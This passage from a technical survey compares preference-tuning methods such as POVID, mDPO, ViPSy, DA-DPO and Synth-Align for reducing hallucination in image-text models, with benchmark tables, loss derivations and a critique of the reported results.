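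POVID had roughly the opposite effect. It improved POPE and recall, so training on planted errors didn't make the model mention fewer objects. However, the full dataset lowered LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet scores. RLHF-V had the best MMHal score at either size and the worst LLaVA-Bench score. Its recall also fell by about 4 points, so part of its apparent accuracy may come from saying less.

None of these datasets improved scores on MM-Vet. Zhou and colleagues had reported gains on that test from every dataset they tried, but they started from LLaVA 1.5. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that their stronger model needed specialised knowledge that the datasets lack. Results from old LLaVA models may therefore not apply to current ones.

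### Which ingredients mattered

To find out what made a preference pair useful, Amirloo and colleagues took examples from VLFeedback and changed one thing at a time. They replaced the rejected answers with copies of the chosen ones in which GPT-4 had planted errors. They then limited the prompts to ones LLaVA had already trained on, and finally limited the chosen answers to those from a single model. Every version has 5,000 pairs.

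| Prompts | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | POPE | MMHal, with image | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Several models | By ranking | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 43.21 |
| Varied | Several models | Planted errors | 85.59 | 3.33 | 86.65 | 37.98 |
| LLaVA's | Several models | Planted errors | 87.63 | 2.96 | 86.55 | 41.47 |
| LLaVA's | GPT-4V | Planted errors | 86.78 | 3.02 | 86.77 | 40.14 |
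| LLaVA's | LLaVA 1.5-7B | Planted errors | 87.52 | 3.01 | 88.64 | 42.16 |

Planted errors did better than ranking on MMHal and LLaVA-Bench but caused a large drop on MM-Vet. Varied prompts didn't help much overall. Most surprisingly, chosen answers from LLaVA 1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one being trained, worked about as well as GPT-4V's. On LLaVA-Bench, the resulting model came within 2 points of one trained on the full VLFeedback dataset, with one-sixteenth as many examples. Its POPE score also rose slightly.

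This agrees well with delta learning, which Geng and colleagues proposed for text a year later. If a model learns mainly from the difference between two answers, there is little reason to pay for a chosen answer from GPT-4V. But GPT-4V had ranked each of the LLaVA answers best among the answers to its prompt, so they weren't a random selection. Amirloo and colleagues point out that a cheaper signal, such as a user's thumbs-up, might be enough to find reasonable answers.

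The quality of the errors seems to matter more. Performance dropped when a less capable model planted them, and when the rejected answers contained obvious signs that they were wrong, such as a sentence stating that the response was incorrect. A useful planted error is one that a person can't spot without looking at the image. These results make BPO's use of Vicuna look questionable, although none of the work discussed here tested BPO's data directly.

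BDHS doesn't need a skilled editor. It beat the 5,000 POVID pairs on POPE, LLaVA-Bench and recall, but barely changed the image-aware MMHal score from its level before training. On the original MMHal-Bench, which penalizes details that the reference answer doesn't mention, its score fell from 2.95 to 2.61. Generating the rejected answers online raised the image-aware score to 2.99, so some of the benefit may depend on using rejected answers that reflect the model's current errors.

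When BDHS hid the image but didn't cut and rejoin sentences, the POPE score stayed at 88.70 and the MMHal score fell to 2.51. The guidance therefore mostly helps with open answers, and the yes/no swaps can't explain the POPE gain. Replacing the mask with noisy pixels lowered the MMHal score to 2.48.

Adding POVID's noisy-image answers to GPT-4V's errors made most scores worse. LLaVA-Bench fell from 81.89 to 80.15, and MMHal from 2.93 to 2.64. Zhou and colleagues had found the combination worked best. The results may differ because of the newer model or the nonsense that the noise produced.

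### A reward model that prefers the planted error

Amirloo and colleagues also tested whether constructed pairs could train a reward model. They trained one from LLaVA 1.5-7B on each of the three datasets, then measured how often each model picked the chosen answer in new pairs from all three. Guessing would give 50%. The last row shows LLaVA 1.6-34B, which compared the answers directly without this reward training.

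| Judge | POVID pairs | RLHF-V pairs | VLFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on POVID | 99% | 24% | 56% |
| Trained on RLHF-V | 12% | 86% | 52% |
| Trained on VLFeedback | 61% | 54% | 81% |
| LLaVA 1.6-34B | 99% | 94% | 91% |

The reward model trained on RLHF-V scored answers with errors planted by GPT-4V above the originals 88% of the time, whereas random guessing would have done so about 50% of the time. The labels can't be the main problem, because LLaVA 1.6-34B's judgments matched nearly all of them in both datasets.

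The likely explanation is that the edited answer is always the chosen one in RLHF-V and always the rejected one in POVID. A reward model can score well on either dataset by learning to recognise the edited answer, without checking it against the image, but that rule picks the wrong answer on the other dataset. Amirloo and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and training on both datasets together made the results more balanced. With LLaVA 1.6-7B as the base, the combined reward model reached 97% on POVID pairs and 68% on RLHF-V pairs, but still only 63% on VLFeedback.

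The POVID reward model was also useless for reinforcement learning. The tuned model's answers collapsed with both algorithms the researchers tried. Training was stable with a reward model trained on VLFeedback, whose pairs are more varied and come from ranking, but the results were no better overall than those from plain DPO on POVID.

A model trained with DPO could learn the same shortcut, since DPO fits the same kind of preference. The improvements on POPE and recall suggest that the model also learns something about images. Still, high accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, such as the 99% here, does not prove that a judge can detect hallucinations.

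### New answers during training

The comparison also included online DPO, with LLaVA 1.6-34B judging the new answers. With POVID's images and questions, online DPO scored 86.49 on POPE, barely above the untrained model and below the 88.09 from the fixed pairs. On LLaVA-Bench, it scored higher than the fixed pairs, 82.61 against 78.63. A model's own answers don't always contain the clear visual error that every POVID pair should have.

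Mixing stored and newly written pairs kept most of the gains from both. The mixed method, which picks one or the other with equal probability for each example, scored 88.03 on POPE and 82.75 on LLaVA-Bench. On RLHF-V, the stored pairs gave little benefit beyond online DPO, which raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 70.58 to 79.66 and did at least as well as the stored pairs on nearly every test.

The value of on-policy data therefore depends on what it replaces and on which model judges it. When LLaVA 1.6-7B judged its own new answers to POVID's prompts, the MMHal score reached only 2.72, compared with 2.94 with the larger judge, and the MM-Vet score fell by 3 points.

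Some of the drops in score came from DPO rather than the preference pairs. When Amirloo and colleagues trained on the full POVID data with IPO, an alternative loss function for such pairs, LLaVA-Bench rose to 82.34 and MM-Vet stayed at 43.99, whereas DPO had lowered both. POPE was half a point lower than with DPO, which is a small drop if the other gains hold up.

### Visual cues instead of planted errors

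Recent work has moved back towards using the model's own answers. In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), Nam and Jeong argue that planted errors and outside corrections both make the training data less like what the model would write. They also think that sampling alone makes too little use of the image. To address both problems, their method, ViPSy, gives the model a list of visual facts before it answers.

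The model writes eight captions of an image, and an image generator draws a new picture from each. A judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each picture with the original, notes the objects that appear in both, and merges the notes into one visual cue. An object that recurs in pictures drawn from different captions is more likely to be in the original, and the comparison with the original should catch invented objects.

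For the photo of the two cups, one caption might add a spoon, and the generator would draw it. The judge should leave the spoon out of its notes because the original has none. The model then writes eight descriptions with the cue in its prompt, and the judge picks the most faithful as the chosen answer and the least faithful as the rejected one. DPO trains on these two answers with only the original image and question as the prompt, so the model has to learn to describe the image faithfully without the cue.

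Nam and Jeong made about 7,000 pairs this way. On Object HalBench, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers with an invented object fell from 51.3% to 4.0%, compared with 31.6% for POVID and 8.6% for RLAIF-V. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.8% to 9.6%, compared with 28.7% for POVID. The comparison includes no coverage or recall score, so the warning about shorter descriptions applies here too. Somewhat reassuringly, accuracy on general tests rose, from 33.4% to 35.4% on MMStar, whose questions require the image, and from 23.3% to 30.6% on MMVP, which tests fine visual details.

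Most of this improvement does not depend on the cue. The untrained model averaged 25.24 across five hallucination measures from the two tests, where lower is better. Sampling without a cue and letting the judge choose reduced the average to 7.14, and the full method reduced it to 3.72. Cues from simple crops of the original image gave 4.76, so most of the benefit is available without an image generator.

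The source of the answers made a much larger difference. When GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-VL-30B or Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the descriptions instead of LLaVA, the average was between 11.22 and 16.00. Both answers in each pair still came from one model, so a matching style within the pair isn't enough to make up for answers unlike those the model in training would write. Apple did get good results with LLaVA 1.5's answers, but LLaVA 1.5 is closely related to LLaVA 1.6 and probably writes much like it. Delta learning suggests another explanation. Eight descriptions by a strong model may all be fairly accurate, which leaves little difference between the best and the worst. Nam and Jeong didn't test the two explanations separately.

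The choice of judge mattered less, since Qwen3-VL-30B and GPT-5 mini agreed with the original judge on 98.4% and 95.8% of the selections. Nam and Jeong acknowledge that the pairs may contain errors from the judge and the image generator. Their data is also mostly about objects in ordinary photographs.

Newer models improved less. The average fell 14% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (from 9.48 to 8.16) and 22% for InternVL3.5-8B (from 8.66 to 6.78), compared with 85% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

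## Pairs that differ only in the image: mDPO

POVID, BDHS and ViPSy try to improve the answers in a preference pair, but both answers still come with the same image. If the model can tell the answers apart by their wording alone, DPO gives it no reason to use the image. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) removed the images to test how much they contribute.

### Training without the images

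The mDPO paper used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small image-text model, on 10,000 VLFeedback pairs whose prompts came from LLaVA's instruction data. One run used the complete pairs, and the other used the same pairs without the images. DPO on the complete pairs raised Bunny's MMHal-Bench score from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6. DPO without the images did about as well or slightly better.

Wang and colleagues call the problem unconditional preference, in which the model learns to prefer one answer whatever the image shows. In the two-cups example, the DPO loss falls just as far if the model makes "two cups and a spoon" less likely for every photo of a table, including photos with a spoon. The pair includes no photo with a spoon, so this harm doesn't affect the loss.

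VLFeedback's mix of answering models probably makes this shortcut easy. But the experiment is weak evidence on its own. Ordinary DPO gained only 0.17 points, which left little room for a difference between the two runs, and MMHal-Bench has just 96 questions and an unreliable grader. The result also shows only that including images in training added little, not that the trained model ignores them when it answers. A further test by Wang and colleagues does support the diagnosis, because increasing the number of pairs improved their own method but not ordinary DPO.

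### A loss that compares images

Their method, mDPO, adds a comparison in which only the image changes. Let $m_w$ be the original image, $m_l$ an image that fits the chosen answer less well, and $q$ the question. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that $y_w$ goes better with $m_w$ than with $m_l$:

$$P = \sigma\big(r(m_w,q,y_w) - r(m_l,q,y_w)\big)$$

DPO expresses each reward as $\beta$ times a log-ratio, plus $\beta \log Z(m,q)$. Substituting this for both rewards and leaving out the $Z$ terms gives the conditional loss:

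$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cond}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l,q)}\right)$$

Both terms contain the same question and the same answer, so the model can't lower this loss by learning which wording to prefer. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of "two cups" by 2 with the original photo and also by 2 with the altered one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin is $0.1 \times (2 - 2) = 0$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$, its value before training. If the log-probability instead rises by 2 with the original photo and falls by 4 with the altered one, the loss drops to 0.437.

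The derivation has a gap, however. In ordinary DPO, $Z$ cancels because both answers share a prompt. Here the images differ, so a term $\beta \log \frac{Z(m_w,q)}{Z(m_l,q)}$ should remain. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) argues that dropping this term shifts the decision boundary by an uncontrolled amount for each training example. If the missing term were 0.5, a margin of 0 would correspond to a preference of $\sigma(0.5)$, about 62%, instead of 50%. The conditional loss may still be a good training signal, but it doesn't follow from DPO's theory as directly as the notation suggests.

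### Keeping the chosen answer likely

Like DPO's loss, the conditional loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. Wang and colleagues found that this often happened with DPO, so they added an anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w,q)} - \delta\right)$$

Wang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0. If the log-probability of "two cups" falls by 1, the anchor loss rises from 0.693 to 0.744, however far the rejected answer's log-probability falls. If the log-probability of "two cups" instead rises by 2, the anchor loss falls to 0.598. The anchor is a penalty that the other two losses can outweigh, although Wang and colleagues write that it forces the chosen answer's reward to be positive. The full mDPO loss adds all three losses with equal weights.

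*PEA-DPO* (2026) similarly distinguishes two failures. A model may not respond to the difference between two images, or it may not reliably give the correct answer even with the right image. The conditional loss targets the first failure, and the anchor helps with the second.

### Fewer hallucinations, mostly from the conditional loss

Wang and colleagues compared mDPO with DPO on the same 10,000 pairs. The hallucination columns show the percentage of answers with a hallucination.

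| Model | MMHal score | MMHal hallucination | Object HalBench | AMBER hallucination | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| With DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| With mDPO | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 57 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| With DPO | 2.14 | 65 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| With mDPO | 2.39 | 54 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

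Part of Bunny's improvement comes from mentioning less, since its coverage fell by 8 points. LLaVA's coverage stayed about the same as before training, so its drop in hallucinations is more convincing. In a human evaluation of Bunny's MMHal-Bench answers, experts rated mDPO's answer as better or equally good in 89% of cases.

With Bunny, about half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from questions with a false premise about the image, one of the benchmark's eight question types. Bunny scored 1.50 on these with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. The conditional loss should improve these answers, because a model can only reject a false premise by checking it against the image. On questions about attributes such as colour, however, Bunny scored 3.08 with mDPO, lower than its 3.92 before preference tuning.

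The conditional loss and the anchor work much better together. Adding only the anchor to DPO raised Bunny's MMHal score from 2.28 to 2.36, and adding only the conditional loss raised it to 2.50, but adding both raised it to 2.96. One plausible reason is that, without an anchor, the model can lower the conditional loss by making the chosen answer less likely with both images, as long as the likelihood falls further with the altered one. Extra anchors that lower the likelihood of the rejected answer, or of the chosen answer with the altered image, brought no clear benefit.

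### Cropping and retrieval

The rejected image $m_l$ has to be wrong for the answer but similar enough to the original to make the comparison hard. Wang and colleagues use a random crop of the original. They give its size as less than 20% of the image and say that too little visual information remains, which suggests that this is the share the crop keeps. With these crops, 27.0% of Bunny's answers on Object HalBench contained an invented object, compared with 33.7% for larger crops of 20% to 50%. With an unrelated image, the rate was 40.7%, only a little better than ordinary DPO, probably because an unrelated image is too easy to tell apart from the original.

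If a random crop still contains both cups, the conditional loss makes "two cups" a less likely answer for that crop, even though it is correct.

*RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead retrieves a similar image from the training set. GPT-4o mini removes words about objects, attributes and relations from the chosen answer, and LLaVA fills the gaps given the similar image. The result is the rejected answer, and the similar image also serves as $m_l$. The average CLIP similarity to a description of the original image was 0.278 for the original, 0.238 for the retrieved image and 0.069 for a random image. The retrieved image is therefore close to the original, perhaps too close at times, since another photo of a table may well have two cups on it.

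Re-Align did better than mDPO on LLaVA-Bench (67.7 against 59.0) but hardly differed on POPE's hardest setting (85.16 against 85.03, with LLaVA-1.5-7B at 85.10 before preference tuning). The two methods used different preference pairs, so we can't tell from these scores whether retrieval is better than cropping. Xing and colleagues also tested the image comparison on their own data. Adding it to DPO raised the ScienceQA score from 66.26 to 68.10 but changed the three POPE scores by less than half a point. Their results for three intermediate weights are identical to two decimal places on all five tests. Separately trained models would hardly ever agree so exactly, so the table may contain an error.

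### Images chosen to provoke hallucination

In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) look for images in which the language prior is most likely to mislead the model. They use an object detector to find an object, mask it, and repeat this until the detector no longer finds it. The model then describes the masked image ten times, and they keep the image if at least five descriptions mention the missing object. Typical cases are a bathroom with no visible sink and a railway with no visible train.

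In their main method, both answers come with the masked image, and the rejected one mentions an object that isn't there. The answers still differ in their text, but the scene now makes the wrong one plausible. The method lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers with an invented object on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 4.0%, compared with 30.7% for mDPO.

Yang and colleagues also tried the masked image as $m_l$, with the original as $m_w$. They added these comparisons to the data of SENTINEL, a method that builds preference pairs one sentence at a time. The Object HalBench figure fell from SENTINEL's 5.5% to 1.5%, and the AMBER hallucination rate fell from 14.6% to 6.7%. But accuracy dropped on all four general tests, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Because they added new images along with the new loss, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of masking rather than cropping. They also didn't report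 coverage.

They blame the losses on the conditional comparison. Suppose the chosen answer is "There are two cups and a plate on the table", and the mask hides only the cups. Training makes the whole answer less likely with the masked image, although the plate is still visible. The model may learn to leave out details it could have described correctly. Yang and colleagues report a much larger drop for earlier methods. Accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, fell from 58.2% to 47.3% with mDPO and 48.0% with Re-Align. But Xing and colleagues measured 57.9% for mDPO and 58.6% for Re-Align with the same starting model. The ten-point gap suggests that the two teams ran the test differently, so neither team's figures are good evidence of how much image comparisons reduce accuracy.

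One remedy is to give the altered image its own correct answer. If $m'$ is a copy of the photo with a spoon added, then "two cups and a spoon" should be more likely with $m'$ than with the original, and the reverse should hold for "two cups". The model can't meet both conditions by treating altered images as bad. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025) provides over 11,000 pairs of images for this kind of training. Its filter keeps pairs that CLIP represents as similar but a purely visual model represents as different, so the images differ in details CLIP tends to miss. *Learning More from Less* (2026) applies the idea to charts and trains on comparisons between answers and between images.

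### P²-DPO and the inheritance from text

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *P²-DPO* that researchers often borrowed from text-only work both the DPO loss and the methods for building pairs, without adapting them to images. They think pairs made by correcting or corrupting text don't teach a model to use visual details better. The no-image experiment supports their criticism of the loss, but they overstate their criticism of the data, since POVID and BDHS already used degraded images to produce rejected answers.

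In P²-DPO, the model writes both answers, using a better and a worse view of the same image. The model's attention shows which region it relies on for an answer. It writes the chosen answer from the original image plus an enlarged crop of that region, and the rejected answer from a copy with the region partly erased. Other pairs use random noise to make the model less sensitive to poor image quality.

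The calibration loss then plays a role similar to mDPO's conditional loss. It trains the model to increase

$$\Delta(y_w) = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_{\text{clear}}, q) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_{\text{erased}}, q),$$

the amount by which the clearer view makes the chosen answer more likely. If the crop shows both cups and the erased copy hides them, "two cups" should be much more probable with the crop.

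On LLaVA-1.5-7B, P²-DPO lowered the AMBER hallucination rate from 36.4% to 26.7%, while DPO on the human-corrected RLHF-V pairs lowered it only to 34.5%. Zhang and colleagues tested the argument more directly on TextVQA questions where the model already attended strongly to the right region. The human corrections didn't help the model use what it had already located, since accuracy was 66.3% before training and 65.7% after DPO on RLHF-V. P²-DPO raised it to 70.1%.

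Removing the calibration loss from the full method raised the hallucination rate from 29.3% to 33.1%. The full method's rate was 26.7% in the main comparison, so differences of a few points deserve some caution.

### Too much training on easy pairs

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue in *DA-DPO* that DPO does poorly on images for a different reason: it gives too much weight to pairs that are already easy to tell apart. "Two cups" against "a parked motorcycle" would be an easy pair, and "two cups" against "three cups" a hard one. When they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on BPO's data, the gap in reward between chosen and rejected answers grew much larger for easy pairs than for hard ones.

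They estimate how easy a pair is from two differences between its answers, one in CLIP's image-text similarity and one in the log-probabilities that LLaVA assigns. They rescale both to lie between 0 and 1, take a weighted average, and add 1. The result, $\hat\beta$, multiplies the reward difference $\Delta r$ in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DA-DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat\beta\, \Delta r)$$

An easy pair has a $\hat\beta$ near 2, and a hard pair has one near 1. The strength of an update is $\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta\,\Delta r)$. At the start, when $\Delta r = 0$, this is 1 for the easy pair and 0.5 for the hard one, so easy pairs count for more. Once $\Delta r$ reaches 2, the strength falls to 0.036 for the easy pair and 0.119 for the hard one. The method therefore lets the model learn easy pairs quickly and then keeps it from increasing their $\Delta r$ much further.

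DA-DPO repaired much of the damage that DPO did to LLaVA-1.5-7B's general abilities. Accuracy on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, fell from 62.0% to 45.3% with DPO but only to 59.8% with DA-DPO. The AMBER hallucination rate was 28.0% with DA-DPO and 35.7% with DPO. Deleting the easiest pairs didn't work as well. The hardest pairs weren't always the most useful, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that some of them are mislabeled, for example because the rejected answer is correct.

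Easy pairs and unconditional preference are separate problems. A pair can be hard and still be decidable from text alone, and DA-DPO doesn't test whether the model needs the image. On 10,000 VLFeedback pairs selected by Wang and colleagues' method, DA-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER to 29.7%, while mDPO had reached 24.5%. On Object HalBench, the figures were 48.3% for DA-DPO and 35.7% for mDPO. The image comparison seems to matter more for reducing hallucination than the balance of easy and hard pairs. Qiu and colleagues consider the two approaches compatible but didn't test them together.

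### Models stronger than LLaVA-1.5

Most of these results come from LLaVA-1.5, the only model Yang and colleagues trained. The table shows AMBER hallucination rates for the methods that researchers also tried on newer models.

| Method | Model | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P²-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4 | 26.7 | 27% |
| P²-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.1 | 38.2 | 2% |
| P²-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0 | 24.9 | 14% |
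| DA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4 | 28.0 | 23% |
| DA-DPO | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.4 | 51.8 | 26% |

The gains from P²-DPO are smaller on the Qwen models, as ViPSy's were, but still present. On MMHal-Bench, however, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained slightly more than LLaVA (0.47 points against 0.46). DA-DPO's reduction in hallucination held up on LLaVA-OneVision, but the model became less informative (its coverage fell from 74.8 to 64.1) and less helpful (its LLaVA-Bench score fell from 80.0 to 73.7).

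Re-Align raised POPE scores on several newer models, usually by less than 2 points, which is small enough that errors in POPE's answer key could matter. Xing and colleagues write that their image comparison also beat plain DPO on a version of LLaVA-1.6, but the table they cite has scores only for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The Qwen experiments don't isolate the effect of the image comparison, because P²-DPO changes the pairs and the loss at the same time. It is therefore unclear whether an image comparison like mDPO's still adds much to DPO on a strong model. Testing this would take few resources. Someone would have to repeat the no-image experiment on a current model, with pairs whose answers all come from that model.

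## Generating the images as well: Synth-Align

The methods described so far all train on existing images, mostly ordinary photographs. Text-only methods aren't limited to existing prompts, because a language model can write new prompts as easily as new answers.

*Self-Instruct* (2022) is an early method for doing this. It starts with 175 human-written instructions, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). A pretrained language model writes new tasks, a filter removes the poor and repetitive ones, and the rest are added to the original set. The same model then trains on the tasks and its own answers to them.

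*Magpie* (2024) doesn't even need the starting instructions. The input to a chat model has three parts, joined end to end:

$$x = T_{\text{pre}} \oplus q \oplus T_{\text{post}}$$

Here $q$ is the user's question, $T_{\text{pre}}$ is a marker that opens the user's turn, and $T_{\text{post}}$ is a marker that closes it and opens the model's answer. Magpie gives the model only $T_{\text{pre}}$, and the model writes a question because one always followed this marker in training. Llama 3 models trained on this kind of data, including preference pairs for DPO, beat a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

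Self-Instruct allows tasks with no input beyond the instruction, such as writing an essay about school safety, but a question about an image also needs the image. A developer can write questions for existing photos, or write a description first and have an image generator draw it. *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* notes that in either case, a filter has to check both the quality of the text and whether the image supports it.

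### From a description to a preference pair

Synth-Align draws its images. Its developers first released it under the name PDS-DPO, with 2,000 to 9,000 pairs, in Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung (2024), *Multimodal Preference Data Synthetic Alignment with Reward Model*. The later version has up to 12,000. Each pair goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a description of an image.
2. Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, draws it four times with different settings.
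3. ImageReward, a reward model for generated images, scores the four, and only the best one stays.
4. GPT-4o writes a question to go with the image.
5. Open image-text models answer the question.
6. ArmoRM, a reward model for text, scores the answers. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

The four drawings differ in their guidance scale, which controls how strongly the description steers the generator. Stable Diffusion turns random noise into an image over many steps. At each step it makes one prediction that uses the description, $v_c$, and one that ignores it, $v_\varnothing$, and combines them:

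$$v = v_\varnothing + s\,(v_c - v_\varnothing)$$

A higher scale $s$ pushes the image further towards the description, but too high a value can make it look unnatural. Wijaya and colleagues used scales of 5, 7, 9 and 11. ImageReward picked the image generated at 7 most often, about 30% of the time, and the one generated at 11 less than 20% of the time. No single scale was best for most descriptions, so it makes sense to generate images at several scales.

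*Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) explains that ImageReward predicts a score from an image and its description. CLIP could do a similar job. Wijaya and colleagues found that ImageReward and CLIP picked the same image for 36.8% of the descriptions, and took this as a sign that the two models' preferences are aligned. But with four images to choose from, random picks would agree 25% of the time. GPT-4o preferred ImageReward's image in 53 of 100 comparisons and CLIP's in 37, with ten ties, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

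Even the best of four images can fail to match the description. If the description mentions two cups, for example, all four images may show three. The preference pair can still be valid, because the models answer a question about the image they are given, and "three cups" would then be the correct answer. But the judge needs the image as input to determine which answer is correct.

### Large gains on one test and almost none on another

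Wijaya and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 pairs. Its MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.36 to 3.49, and the share of its answers with a hallucination fell from 51.0% to 25.0%. GPT-4V also scored 3.49 in their comparison, with hallucinations in 28.1% of its answers. LLaVA's scores on six general benchmarks rose too. MM-Vet rose from 31.1 to 34.1, and VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about photos, rose from 50.0 to 55.3. MMMU and SEED rose by only 0.2 points each.

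The AMBER results are much weaker. The share of mentioned objects that the model invented fell only from 7.7% to 7.5%, and coverage dropped from 51.6 to 49.7. GPT-4V had a rate of 4.6% and a coverage of 67.1, so Synth-Align still left LLaVA far behind GPT-4V at describing images. RLAIF-V had already lowered the rate to 3.0% with the same starting model, and Nam and Jeong later reported 1.8% for ViPSy. AMBER is probably the better guide here because MMHal-Bench is small and its grader is unreliable.

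The remaining hallucination results are harder to interpret. The first two columns of scores come from Object HalBench, and the last two from POPE. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented | POPE accuracy | POPE precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.9 | 89.1 |
| With 2,000 pairs | 47.3 | 35.9 | 82.1 | 96.8 |
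| With 9,000 pairs | 40.7 | 24.8 | 87.6 | 97.8 |
| With 12,000 pairs | 39.0 | 23.6 | 88.1 | 97.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 11.7 | 6.8 | 86.5 | 95.7 |
| With 9,000 pairs | 14.0 | 8.5 | 84.9 | 96.2 |
| With 12,000 pairs | 10.0 | 5.9 | 86.6 | 94.9 |

With 9,000 pairs, fewer of LLaVA-1.5's captions contain an invented object, but the invented share of all the objects it mentions nearly doubles. Much shorter captions could explain both results. But if each affected caption still had as many invented objects as before, the model would have to mention about 69% fewer objects overall, which is very unlikely because AMBER coverage drops by only 2 points.

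A mismatch between tests is a more likely explanation. The table's figures for untrained LLaVA (66.8%), VLFeedback, LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V are the same as in the POVID paper, so Wijaya and colleagues may have copied these rows and tested their own models under different conditions. When Nam and Jeong ran Object HalBench on untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B, they found invented objects in 51.3% of answers and 25.9% of mentions. Against that baseline, Synth-Align's 40.7% and 24.8% would be a moderate improvement on the first measure and a tiny one on the second. Comparing different amounts of Synth-Align data is probably safer, and both measures improve steadily as the number of pairs grows.

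POPE precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct. Half of the questions have "yes" as the right answer, so we can estimate recall $R$, the share of objects in the image that the model confirms, from accuracy $A$ and precision $P$:

$$R = \frac{P\,(2A - 1)}{2P - 1}$$

This gives a recall of about 82% for untrained LLaVA-1.5 and about 77% for the version trained on 9,000 pairs. The share of absent objects that the model wrongly reports as present falls from about 10% to 2%. The training therefore made the model less likely to answer yes, which removes most false confirmations but also makes it miss more real objects. With only 2,000 pairs, recall drops to about 66%, and accuracy is lower than before training.

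On LLaVA-1.6, a stronger model, the 9,000 pairs made three of the four scores worse. With 3,000 more pairs, three scores were slightly better than before training and precision was slightly worse. Since such a small change in the data reversed the direction of the effect, the effect is probably close to zero.

### Choosing answers without the image

ArmoRM is built on Llama 3 8B, a language model that accepts only text. The formula that Wijaya and colleagues give for scoring answers also leaves out the image. With $q$ as the question and $y_i$ as the answers, the choice amounts to

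$$y_w = \arg\max_{y_i}\, r(q, y_i), \qquad y_l = \arg\min_{y_i}\, r(q, y_i).$$

ArmoRM therefore gives "two cups" the same score whether or not the image contains a spoon, and the same is true of "two cups and a spoon". If it scores detailed answers higher, it will always pick the one that mentions a spoon. Judges that work from the image or a caption have at least some information about what the image shows.

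ArmoRM can still detect some faults without the image. Wijaya and colleagues describe the rejected answers as speculative, redundant or unclear. One of their sample answers, about a metro train crossing a bridge, lists riverbanks that passengers can "possibly" see and a cityscape that "may include other bridges". Such guesses are often wrong, so a model that learns to guess less will probably hallucinate less. ArmoRM may also favour answers from the stronger models because they are better written, and those answers are probably more accurate on average. In that case, the pairs would contain some information about the images even though ArmoRM had no access to them.

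This would explain the mixed results fairly well. A model that guesses less should do better on MMHal-Bench, where the grader often penalises details that the reference answer lacks, and should say yes less often on POPE. But it wouldn't necessarily get better at recognising what is in an image, and it didn't on AMBER. The gains on general benchmarks are harder to explain through caution alone, and may come from the stronger models' better answers.

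It also means that Synth-Align's pairs have the weakness mDPO was designed to fix, since a text-only model has already distinguished the chosen answer from the rejected one in every pair. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists bias towards a textual style as one of three main problems with existing preference data for images, along with unreliable labels and no record of how strong each preference is.

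A simple remedy would be to give ArmoRM the description that GPT-4 wrote for the image. Unlike a photograph, which would need a caption, each synthetic image already has a description because it was generated from one. ArmoRM could then reject "three cups" if the description mentions two. It would make mistakes whenever the image didn't match its description, so the images would need a much stricter filter than picking the best of four. Replacing ArmoRM with a reward model that accepts images would avoid the problem.

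### Generated images against photographs

Synth-Align doesn't show whether generated images are as useful as photographs, because the competing methods use different questions, answers and judges as well as different images. A fair test has to change only the images.

*Synth²* (2024) tested generated images for captioning. One model was trained on human-written captions with their original images, and another on the same captions with generated images. On LTIP, one of the two collections used, the generated images led to slightly better results. The suggested reason is that the generated images add variation, while each original image stays the same throughout training.

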